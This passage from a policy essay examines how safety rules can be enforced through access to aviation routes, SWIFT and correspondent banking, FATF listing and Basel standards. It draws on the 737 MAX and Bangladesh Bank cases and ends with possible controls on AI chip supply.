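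The average audit score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, across 159 countries. Countries averaged 78 per cent for passing aviation laws but 57 per cent for resolving the safety problems they found, only two points higher than ten years earlier. Passing a law is easier than paying inspectors and grounding an airline that employs thousands of people.

ICAO also compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones. Fifty scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15, for an overall gain of about 5 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that the audits improve oversight, which may well be true, but the comparison has no control group. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly on the basis of past results, and a country with an unusually bad score will tend to do better the next time even if the audits have no effect.

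### Losing access to routes

A bad audit score carries no automatic penalty, but countries with valuable routes can impose one. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the agency has assessed foreign regulators since 1992, using the same eight elements of safety oversight as ICAO. A later FAA notice with the same title (2024) reports that two-thirds of the authorities in the initial assessments had deficient oversight.

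A regulator that passes is in Category 1, and one that fails is in Category 2. If a regulator drops to Category 2, an airline from that country that already flies to Los Angeles can keep that flight, as Flight Safety Foundation explained when Malaysia failed in 2019, but it cannot add a route to New York. American airlines also have to stop selling seats on its flights under their own flight numbers, a practice called codesharing. The penalty affects every airline in the country that wants to expand in the United States, however safe it is, so the airlines have a reason to press their government for better oversight.

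The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014 after finding 33 areas of concern (Wings, 2014). India hired more inspectors and regained Category 1 in April 2015. The FAA scheduled another review for 16 to 20 November 2026, with India's Category 1 rating again at stake (IANS, *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week*, 2026). Mexico has given its regulator more money and 100 new staff to avert a downgrade (airliners.de, *FAA-Herabstufung*). This is fairly good evidence that the threat of a downgrade gets governments to spend money, though hiring inspectors does not guarantee that the inspectors will use their powers.

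The cost of a downgrade is harder to measure. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) cites earlier research that found harm to the aviation sector. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet within months of Malaysia's downgrade, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

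The American threat is also weaker against countries whose airlines don't need American routes. Thailand failed the American audit in 2015 just after Thai Airways closed its Los Angeles service, so the downgrade had no immediate effect on its international flights. Aviation Week's *USA downgrades Thailand’s aviation safety to Category 2* warned that other countries might add their own restrictions, because many treat the rating as a global standard.

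European governments learned that denying airlines access works better as a penalty when neighbouring countries do it together. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) describes a foreign airline that some of them banned in 2005 while others still accepted it. The airline flew to the nearest airports that would take it, and its passengers finished the journey by bus. Airlines from the countries that had imposed bans also suffered retaliation. The EU adopted a common list of banned airlines in 2006. By July 2026, the list covered 154 airlines, and the EU had found safety oversight lacking in 16 countries, according to Wood's *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (2026).

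An airline can still fly to countries that do not enforce the rules. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register, many without their owners' consent. Flight Safety Foundation (2023) found that re-registered aircraft were flying to airports outside Russia and Belarus. It argued that the receiving countries had a duty to check that the aircraft met ICAO's standards. Those countries gain passengers and trade from the flights, so they have a reason to check less strictly.

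### Whether the audits prevent accidents

Flying has become much safer since ICAO's audits began, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to them, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved. According to ICAO's report, the number of fatal accidents is well below what it would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. ICAO credits technology and other safety measures as well as its audits.

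Comparisons between countries face a similar difficulty. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, compared ICAO's members using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. They found that compliance with international standards was related to fatalities, but national income and population were also associated with fatality rates. A rich country can afford both good inspectors and new aircraft, so the relationship does not prove that better inspection saved lives.

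The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade group, runs its own audit of airlines. In 2025, airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for others, according to Avionews. These figures are not adjusted for where the airlines fly or how old their aircraft are. Airlines that were already safe may also be more likely to seek and pass the audit.

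Accidents are now so rare that a better test of whether access rules prevent crashes would take a long time. The global rate in 2025 was 2.2 per million departures, according to Asian Aviation. At that rate, a country with 200,000 departures a year would have about four accidents in ten years. If a stricter regulator cut this to two, the drop could easily be luck. The evidence that access rules improve what governments do is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent crashes, although it would be surprising if competent inspection made no difference.

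### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators also save work by relying on each other's approval of new aircraft designs. The regulator in the manufacturer's country examines and certifies each new design. Others usually check selected points and accept the rest, which is a form of mutual recognition. After the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, regulators around the world largely relied on its work.

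The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. It had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials who agreed did not know how much more powerful Boeing had made the software. On 29 October 2018, MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

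China grounded its fleet on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU barred the model from their airspace the next day, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding it. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The satellites received this data in the band that governments had allocated after MH370.

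Suppose a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a second regulator makes an equally good and fully independent check, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent. Under mutual recognition, the second regulator accepts the first one's certificate instead, so the chance stays at 10 per cent and a missed flaw would reach passengers in both countries.

Each country still controlled its own airspace and could act without the FAA's consent, which limited the damage. Other regulators also became more cautious about accepting the FAA's judgement. The FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX to fly in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Repeating every test in every country would be very expensive, so closer checks of the most safety-critical systems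 are probably a better remedy than abandoning mutual recognition.

### Sharing an accident investigation

Ethiopia led the investigation of the second crash because Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention assigns that job to the country where an accident happens. If an aircraft is lost in international waters, the country that registered it leads the investigation, which is why Malaysia did so for MH370.

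The lead country must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each may send a representative who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest lines of inquiry. Affected countries have no such right under the AI incident arrangements described earlier. The United States took part in the Ethiopian investigation because the 737 MAX was designed and built there. French investigators downloaded the flight recorders in Paris because Ethiopia did not have the equipment.

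Countries have reasons to investigate crashes together. The country leading the investigation needs the manufacturer's engineers, and the manufacturer's country wants to find a fault before it causes another crash. But a manufacturer would rather investigators blamed the pilots, and an airline would rather they blamed the aircraft. Annex 13 reduces this conflict by making prevention the only purpose of an investigation and leaving blame to the courts. It also lets participating countries comment on a draft of the final report. Ethiopia published its report in December 2022. The American investigators thought it paid too little attention to the crew's performance and was wrong about why the sensor had failed, so they published their objections separately.

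The country leading an accident investigation should publish its final report within a year if possible, but many investigations take longer or never finish. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas that ICAO audits, at 56 per cent, because many countries lack the necessary laws, staff and money. The International Federation of Airworthiness hopes that a clearer guide to each country's role will help more investigations finish. It also welcomes a new IATA database of safety recommendations from accident reports, which makes it easier for airlines to learn from accidents in other countries.

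## Payment messages, banking access and financial safety rules

Unlike an airline, which needs permission from governments to fly abroad, a bank that sends money abroad mainly needs other banks to deal with it. Those banks can refuse for their own reasons, so private firms do much of the enforcement of international banking rules.

### One payment from Oslo to Kampala

Suppose a coffee roaster in Oslo owes $50,000 to an exporter in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. Their banks have never dealt with each other, and neither can use the American systems that settle large dollar payments. Each bank keeps dollars in an account at a bigger bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank. Leaving fees aside, the payment takes four steps:

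1. The Oslo bank takes the money from the roaster's account and sends its correspondent a message asking it to pay the exporter's bank.
2. The correspondent deducts $50,000 from the Oslo bank's account and pays the Kampala bank's correspondent through an American payment system.
3. The second correspondent adds $50,000 to the Kampala bank's account and sends the bank a message about the payment.
4. The Kampala bank credits the exporter.

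The messages in steps 1 and 3 travel through SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a bank-owned cooperative. SWIFT delivers the instructions and confirms which bank sent them, but it doesn't move any money.

Banks' computers can process a payment without a clerk only if the banks use the same message format and the same codes for banks and currencies. Clerks could type out a single payment by hand, but SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages in 2016, or about 18 million a day. Banking on this scale needs a common format to function.

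There are two ways to shut out the Kampala bank. If SWIFT disconnects it, its correspondent still holds its dollars, and the two banks can try to exchange instructions through a slower channel. If the correspondent closes the account, the Kampala bank has nowhere to receive dollars, even if its SWIFT connection still works. The US government can order the correspondent to close the account because the correspondent is in New York. Losing the account is therefore usually worse than losing SWIFT, although SWIFT gets more attention.

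Banks created SWIFT without a treaty. Farrell and Newman (2019) recount in *Weaponized Interdependence* that banks used to send instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, developed its own replacement and hoped to sell it to others. Its competitors in Europe and the United States didn't want to depend on it, so they founded SWIFT in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

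SWIFT had about 500 users in 1977 and 11,000 by 2016, and it became harder to leave as it grew. Like Marconi's company, SWIFT turned some customers away. It refused to connect the French post office, La Poste, because La Poste was not a traditional bank. SWIFT promised to change its membership rules in 1997, after the European Commission found that it had a monopoly.

### Security rules after the Bangladesh Bank theft

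On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, hackers inside the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. SWIFT had no reason to reject the orders, because the hackers were using the bank's own credentials. The transfers were also harder for the bank to notice, because the hackers had tampered with its software to hide them and the Bangladeshi weekend begins on Friday.

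The New York Fed held back 30 of the orders but carried out five, worth $101 million. A $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka failed after an intermediary bank questioned the hackers' misspelling of "foundation". The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

Thieves had taken about $12 million from an Ecuadorian bank in a similar way a year earlier. SWIFT did not learn of it until after the Bangladesh theft, so it could not warn other users. The bank had little to gain by publicising its loss, and an AI developer has similarly little to gain by publicising a near miss.

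SWIFT responded with its Customer Security Programme, which sets security rules for every user. For example, banks must separate their SWIFT computers from the general office network, restrict access to them and watch for unusual transactions. The 2026 rules contain 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* says that new controls start as advisory and that users get up to 18 months to prepare for changes.

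Every user must report once a year, between July and December, which controls it meets. SWIFT initially took users' word for it, which it called self-attestation. It now also requires an independent assessment, but a bank's own internal auditors can do it. New users must report before they can start using the network, according to the software company Finastra.

If the Kampala bank has not yet separated its SWIFT computers, it can admit this and give a date for fixing the problem without automatically losing its connection. According to Swift's *Customer Security Programme*, financial supervisors can see the report, and so can other banks if the Kampala bank grants them access. It can refuse, but its correspondent may then suspect serious security problems. Most of the pressure comes from supervisors and other banks, and it is weaker on a user that others cannot easily drop. For example,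 the New York Fed would probably not have closed a central bank's account over one missing control.

Conditions here favour piggybacking because the rule protects the network that users want to keep, and a bank that follows it also protects its own money. SWIFT reported that 89 per cent of users had filed by the first deadline, at the end of 2017. Banks seldom publicise failed attempts, so it is harder to tell how many thefts the programme has prevented. Some thefts still succeeded, including one in May 2018 in which hackers stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile.

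### Listing countries with weak controls on dirty money

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money, often by moving it through several accounts and countries. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight it. The FATF's 40 recommendations require countries, among other things, to make laundering a crime and to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

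Experts from other countries review how well each country follows these standards. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its public "grey list" if the country agrees to fix them. It can put a country that doesn't cooperate on its blacklist, which has long included North Korea and Iran. The FATF asks governments to take measures against blacklisted countries, but the grey list carries no formal restrictions.

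Banks react to the grey list anyway. Suppose the Kampala bank's correspondent earns $60,000 a year from the account and spends $40,000 checking its payments. Once Uganda is on the list, the correspondent checks more carefully and spends $70,000. It now loses $10,000 a year, and it could face a large fine if it misses something. It may close the account even if the Kampala bank has done nothing wrong.

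The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement" (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). As with an American aviation downgrade, even careful firms in the listed country have a reason to press their government for reform. South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete, and left it in October 2025 after completing them.

#### How much a listing costs

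*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates how much foreign money countries lose when they are put on the grey list. It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017, and its main analysis covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

A listed country may also have a weak economy or an unstable government, which would put off investors anyway. The researchers had 2,842 variables that might account for such differences, far too many for an ordinary regression. They narrowed these down with a lasso, a type of regression that drops variables that add little to its predictions. They used one lasso to pick the variables that best predicted capital inflows and another to pick those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression,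 adjusting for every variable that either lasso had picked.

The study found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would therefore receive about $760 million less in foreign investment and loans each quarter around the time of its listing.

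The size of this estimate is uncertain. It covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and it falls to 4.8 per cent with only one quarter on either side. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a listing. The method also can't adjust for unmeasured factors, such as a scandal that alarms both investors and the FATF.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. Their figure is smaller partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the FATF's review, so it may understate the full cost of failing a review. These two studies make it fairly likely that listing puts real financial pressure on governments, although some older studies found little or no effect.

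#### How much criminal money it stops

Financial pressure on governments doesn't necessarily hurt criminals. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that global anti-money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

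Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. That is eleven times Pol's figure, but still very little.

Interception rates also leave out some of the benefit. If the controls force a drug dealer to pay a launderer 10 per cent of the takings, crime becomes less profitable even if the police seize nothing. Bank records can also help convict people whose money is long gone. Nobody knows how large these effects are. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) calls the system complicated, expensive and seemingly "far from effective", but notes that its efficacy is hard to measure.

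The FATF has had more success in getting countries to change their laws than in getting them to enforce those laws, as is also the case in aviation. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether the laws work in practice.

#### Countries that banks drop

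When banks leave a country altogether, they also cut off people who have nothing to do with crime. According to the IMF, only two of Belize's nine banks still had correspondents offering full services in 2016. In Britain, Barclays decided in 2013 to close the accounts of several companies that sent money to Somalia, a country with hardly any formal banking system, where many families relied on relatives abroad.

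Dropping a country can also undermine the fight against money laundering, because people who lose their bank may turn to cash or informal dealers, which are harder to trace. Kida and Paetzold found that the unexplained part of countries' balance of payments rose slightly after a listing, which suggests that some money moved to informal channels but most of the decline was real.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that a country that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the inflows it had lost, probably because rebuilding relationships with correspondent banks is expensive. A government that completes every reform may therefore not regain full banking access, which weakens its reason to reform. The FATF tells banks to assess customers individually instead of dropping whole groups, but it doesn't pay for the extra checks.

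### Bank capital rules without a gate

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after the day's payments in Germany had ended but while it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and were waiting for dollars in return. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped paying out from its account, so the dollars did not arrive.

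The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later that year. The committee is best known for its standards on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the first standard, agreed in 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of its loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

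The Basel Committee finished the last part of its Basel III reforms in December 2017. These limit how far big banks can use their own models to make their assets look safer. Suppose a bank's assets count as €100 billion under the standard method but only €60 billion under its own model. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank would need €4.8 billion in capital under its own model. Once the reforms are fully in force, it must count at least 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion, which raises the required capital to €5.8 billion.

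Countries were supposed to start applying these reforms in January 2023, but many were late:

- **Japan** applied them to its large international banks by March 2024.
- **The EU** applied most of them in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks to January 2027.
- **Britain** postponed its main start date to January 2027.
- **The United States** proposed its version in July 2023 and then reworked it after banks objected. It still had no final rule at the start of 2026.

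The EU and Britain both cited the American delay as a reason for their own. A cooperation problem would produce this pattern, since each country worries that stricter rules will disadvantage its own banks if others wait.

Microsoft's collection of lessons for AI covers the Basel Committee and the FATF in the same chapter, but a country has much less to lose by ignoring the Basel Committee than the FATF. The committee also reviews its members' rules, and in 2014 it judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades, but European banks kept their SWIFT connections and their accounts in New York.

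As a weaker form of access control, a country can refuse to let a foreign bank open a branch if the bank's home country supervises it badly. American law has required regulators to consider this since 1991. But regulators judge supervision in general, so a missed Basel deadline doesn't by itself lead to a lost licence. The control also has no effect on banks that don't operate abroad.

### Cutting off Iran and Russia

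Governments have also used the payment system for purposes that have little to do with making it safer. Farrell and Newman argue that when a network depends on a few central hubs, the governments with power over those hubs can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). They call this weaponised interdependence.

SWIFT resisted sharing its records for years. When the FATF asked for them in 1992, SWIFT compared itself to a telephone company and told the FATF to ask the banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get the data. SWIFT was in a poor position to refuse because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The programme was secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. European governments eventually accepted it, as long as Washington shared what it learned.

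The second use began with Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2012, a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March, the EU banned messaging services to the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30. Iran's negotiators made reconnection a priority and got it in the 2015 nuclear deal. This suggests that exclusion gave the United States and Europe bargaining power, although Iran was also under severe sanctions on its oil.

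In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened new penalties. The EU opposed cutting Iran off again, but SWIFT removed major Iranian banks. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels that Washington could not block. Britain, France and Germany then set up a company called INSTEX for trade with Iran. Few companies would risk their American business to use it, so it completed only one transaction before the three countries closed it in 2023.

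After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks. It initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, through which European countries paid for Russian energy. The cut-off did not stop the war, and its effect is hard to isolate because Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted trade. In July 2025, the EU banned nearly all transactions with the Russian banks it had removed from SWIFT and with 22 others, which suggests that blocking payment messages had left too many other ways to pay.

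### Chinese and Russian alternatives

Farrell and Newman predicted that countries that feared exclusion would try to isolate themselves from these networks or build their own. Russia began work on a messaging system called SPFS in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed removing the country from SWIFT. SPFS kept payments inside Russia running in 2022. By early 2024, Russia's central bank counted only 159 foreign users, in 20 countries. The EU and the United States have since discouraged others from joining, and the US Treasury has warned foreign banks that they risk sanctions if they do.

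China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is much bigger. It settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. China Daily reports that it started a decade ago with 19 direct participants, which have their own accounts in the system, and 176 indirect ones, which use it through direct participants. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报).

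Conflict seems to increase the use of CIPS. The system handled a record average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) a day in March, after the American attacks on Iran, when demand for yuan to pay for oil reportedly rose (FXC Intelligence, 2026). By May the daily average had fallen to 674 billion yuan, still 5 per cent more than a year earlier.

But CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions, so a bank that lost SWIFT could not move all its business to CIPS. FXC Intelligence also reports that the yuan accounts for less than 3 per cent of payments through SWIFT, compared with 51 per cent for the dollar. That understates the yuan's role, since some payments bypass SWIFT. The Chinese news site Caixin (财新网) reports in *潘功胜：人民币在国际支付中占比在6%-7% 排全球第三* (2026) that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan's share at 6 to 7 per cent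 once CIPS and transfers within banks are included.

China is also building a separate platform for its digital currency. Li (2026) reports in *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* that the first members include banks operating in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand. Such a platform could eventually settle payments without correspondent banks, but joining it doesn't show that a bank has stopped using them.

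Access to dollars still gives Washington power over payments in other currencies. In December 2023, President Biden threatened sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Over the following months, several large Chinese banks delayed or rejected payments from Russia, including payments in yuan. They had a working alternative to SWIFT but did not want to lose their dollar accounts in New York.

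Exclusion has therefore weakened the network's hold mainly on countries that have already lost access and on trade with China. Russia now has less to lose from another disconnection, and a Chinese bank, if disconnected, could keep more of its business than in 2012. The bank in Kampala could use CIPS to pay Chinese suppliers, but the Norwegian roaster still pays in dollars. The bank would probably join CIPS, keep its American correspondent and continue to follow the rules that the correspondent cares about.

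## When a safety rule can be attached to coordination that countries already need

Countries and companies have a stronger incentive to accept a safety rule when refusing it would cut them off from something they need. Under a 1910 law, a large foreign steamer could not leave an American port for a long voyage without a working radio, so shipping lines that refused the rule risked losing access to ports they needed. In 2012, dozens of governments declined to sign the Dubai telecommunications treaty but kept their connections to the telephone network, which they also needed.

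### Does technical cooperation spread by itself?

In a 1943 pamphlet, the political scientist David Mitrany proposed separate international agencies for shared needs such as transport, an approach called functionalism. He hoped these agencies would gradually bring countries together and in time "make frontiers meaningless". Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, explains that each agency would get its authority from its function and have none beyond it. Mitrany thought that legal pacts like the League of Nations failed because governments cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing the pact, and that agencies that met practical needs would not have this weakness.

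The American political scientist Ernst Haas used the term "spillover" to describe how cooperation might spread from one field to another. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s. A common market in coal and steel works badly if the members' transport policies obstruct the movement of raw materials, so they come under pressure to cooperate on transport too. According to *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009), later writers called this functional spillover and distinguished two other kinds. In political spillover, officials and interest groups start looking to the new institutions for solutions. In cultivated spillover, the institutions' own staff push for a larger role.

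Haas at first expected spillover to happen automatically and produce a European political community within about twelve years. But in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community by keeping French representatives away from its meetings. Haas declared the theory obsolete in the mid-1970s, but it regained support when European integration sped up a decade later. Niemann and Schmitter accept that it can't explain integration everywhere, because it assumes the members are democracies with fairly developed economies. It is therefore a poor guide to relations between the United States and China.

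Functional spillover helps predict which safety rules a host arrangement will acquire without outside pressure. Banks need to know that a payment message is genuine, so SWIFT had its own reasons to adopt security rules. But it can carry a drug dealer's payment messages as reliably as anyone else's, so governments had to impose the rules against money laundering. Likewise, companies whose AI agents trade with one another need to verify identities, so they have their own reasons to adopt rules for that. But the agents can trade just as well if nobody has tested the underlying model for its ability to help design a pathogen, so a rule requiring such tests would probably need outside pressure.

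Mitrany's critics think he underestimated politics. *International functionalism and democracy* reports that several of them find it naive to assume nobody would contest international technocrats' decisions. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* similarly faults him for suggesting that experts could settle political conflicts by debate. The Dubai conference is evidence for the critics' view, since governments there could not even agree on a rule about spam.

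### What happens when negotiators tie two issues together

Governments can also connect two matters deliberately, which scholars call issue linkage. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or widen the range of possible deals, but can also narrow or destroy it. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, reviews three forms of linkage:

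- **Negotiation linkage:** Governments bargain over both issues at once. A small country might accept stricter labour standards in return for lower tariffs.
- **Participation linkage:** Governments threaten sanctions on one issue to get a country to join an agreement on another.
- **Enforcement linkage:** Governments punish a breach of one agreement by withdrawing benefits under another.

Piggybacking mainly uses participation and enforcement linkage, neither of which automatically makes a rule stronger. Conconi recounts a result by the economists Bernheim and Whinston that linking two agreements achieves nothing if they are alike and independent, because it doubles both the gain from cheating and the penalty. Linkage helps when one agreement has a larger penalty than it needs to deter cheating.

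Suppose a country would gain 1 point by breaking a trade agreement and lose 5 in retaliation, while it would gain 4 by breaking a safety agreement and lose 2. Separately, the trade agreement holds and the safety agreement fails. If the other countries respond to any breach by ending both agreements, a country that breaks both gains 5 and loses 7, so both hold. But if losing the trade agreement costs only 2 points, a country that breaks both gains 5 and loses 4, so both agreements fail, even though the trade agreement would have survived without the link.

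*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes successful linkage as reallocating "slack enforcement power", so the size of the added commitment matters. In *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, Conconi (2001) uses a model of trade and pollution and finds that requiring countries to accept both agreements or neither is more likely to help when the stakes in pollution are small compared with those in trade. If reducing pollution is expensive, a country may prefer to stay out of both.

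Putting a safety rule into a popular agreement doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Conconi's 2018 survey cites a comparison of 14 EU and 14 American trade agreements. The EU agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's remit, but many of the EU's provisions were not legally enforceable.

### When a member will stay and comply

A simple condition shows how much a host arrangement can ask of its members. Let B be the yearly value of access to a member and O the value of its outside option. Let C be the yearly cost of following the safety rule, after subtracting any benefit the member gets from it. A member that complies ends up with B − C, and one that leaves gets O. It stays and complies if:

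C ≤ B − O

If access is worth 100 to a member, its outside option is worth 40 and the safety rule imposes a burden of 30, the member gets 70 by complying and 40 by leaving, so it stays. If a rival network raises the outside option to 80, the member leaves. It would still have accepted a rule with a burden of 20 or less, so countries can still attach a safety rule when there is a rival network, but the rule has to be less burdensome.

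A member stays only if it can bear the combined cost of all the rules attached to the host. In the first example, the member can bear a total cost of up to 60. The safety rule costs it 30, so if governments add sanctions that cost it another 35, the total is 65 and it leaves, even though it would have accepted either one alone.

The condition assumes that others notice every breach, but a member may be able to stay and cheat without being caught. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating carries an expected loss of p × (B − O), so complying is worthwhile only if C is no more than that. In the first example, the chance must be at least one in two. If it is only one in three, the expected loss from cheating is 20, less than the 30 lost by complying. Whoever controls access must therefore be able to see the dangerous conduct, or reliable evidence of it, when deciding whether to let a member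 in.

### When a threat of exclusion is credible

Exclusion also hurts the country or company that imposes it. A threat to exclude is therefore credible only if the one making it values compliance with the rule more than the business it would lose. If a supplier earns 20 a year from a customer and values the customer's compliance at 15 a year, it will probably keep selling, and the customer will expect it to.

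Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example of a threat that worked. The United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them and allowed the EU to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start, so the EU never imposed them.

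Countries can make a threat of exclusion more credible by choosing a penalty that harms them less. When the United States downgrades a country's aviation safety rating, it blocks only new flights by that country's airlines. This keeps the airlines from growing but does little harm to American airports and passengers.

Members can also compensate whoever bears most of the cost. Eichner and Pethig (2015) used numerical models of climate agreements to study threats of a trade embargo against countries that stay outside. Depending on the assumptions, the threat was sometimes unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have held the agreement together but the threat was not credible, and payments among the members could sometimes make it credible. Suppose one exporter loses 10 by enforcing a rule that it values at 6, while its partner loses 1 and values the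 rule at 8. The exporter would refuse to enforce the rule without compensation. If the partner pays it 5, the exporter gains 1 overall and the partner gains 2.

Whoever can exclude others must also want the safety rule. Governments may be willing to cut off access for another purpose, as the United States and Europe were with Iranian banks, but have no interest in doing so for safety.

### Radio, aviation and finance compared

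The table applies these conditions to seven rules from the three industries.

| Rule and host arrangement | Would refusing cost more than complying? | Would the excluder act? | Can it see breaches? | Does it want the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment on ships, through access to ports | Yes, for lines that need the ports | Yes | Yes, in port | Yes | Ships carried radios, though a watch at sea was harder to check |
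| Network security articles, through the Dubai treaty | No | No | Partly | Divided | Many governments declined to sign and kept their connections |
| Competent aviation oversight, through air routes | Yes, for countries that want new routes | Yes, with a limited penalty | Laws and staffing, yes; daily practice, less so | Yes | Governments hired inspectors, but many still fail to resolve the problems they find |
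| No jamming of satellite navigation, through air routes | No, for a government at war | Yes, but Russia had already lost European routes | Often | Yes | Jamming continues |
| Computer security at banks, through SWIFT | Yes, and the rule also protects the bank | Less likely against important users | Partly, through yearly reports | Yes | Most users reported on time, but some thefts still succeeded |
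| Laws against money laundering, through correspondent banks | Usually | Yes, if an account becomes unprofitable | Laws, yes; laundering, rarely | Governments do; banks mainly want to avoid fines | Countries changed their laws, but authorities seize little criminal money |
| Bank capital standards, through the Basel Committee | No | No | Yes | Divided | Several members missed the deadline |

These ratings depend partly on judgement, and three industries are too few for a statistical test. But the rules that worked best concern things an outsider can check, such as a radio, a law or the number of inspectors. Exclusion has done less to change conduct that outsiders cannot see.

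The Basel row shows that visibility isn't enough if a breach doesn't cost anyone access.

### What each AI host arrangement could reach

#### Chips

Chip supply has the largest gap between having access and relying on the best alternative. Belfield argues that companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay at the frontier, so a supplier can threaten to cut off even a customer that already has many chips. A cutoff would take time to have an effect. If the compute used for frontier models doubles every year, a developer that is cut off with enough chips to match the leaders will have half of what it needs after one year and an eighth after three.

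A chip rule could cover large-scale training, because such training takes a great many chips in data centres that inspectors can visit. Belfield would mostly leave small-scale compute alone. Somebody would still need to check what the chips are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that could confirm compliance with agreed rules without revealing a country's secrets. Countries would rely on the chip instead of a third party, because a body that all the major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find or create. Chips already in use would not have the mechanism.

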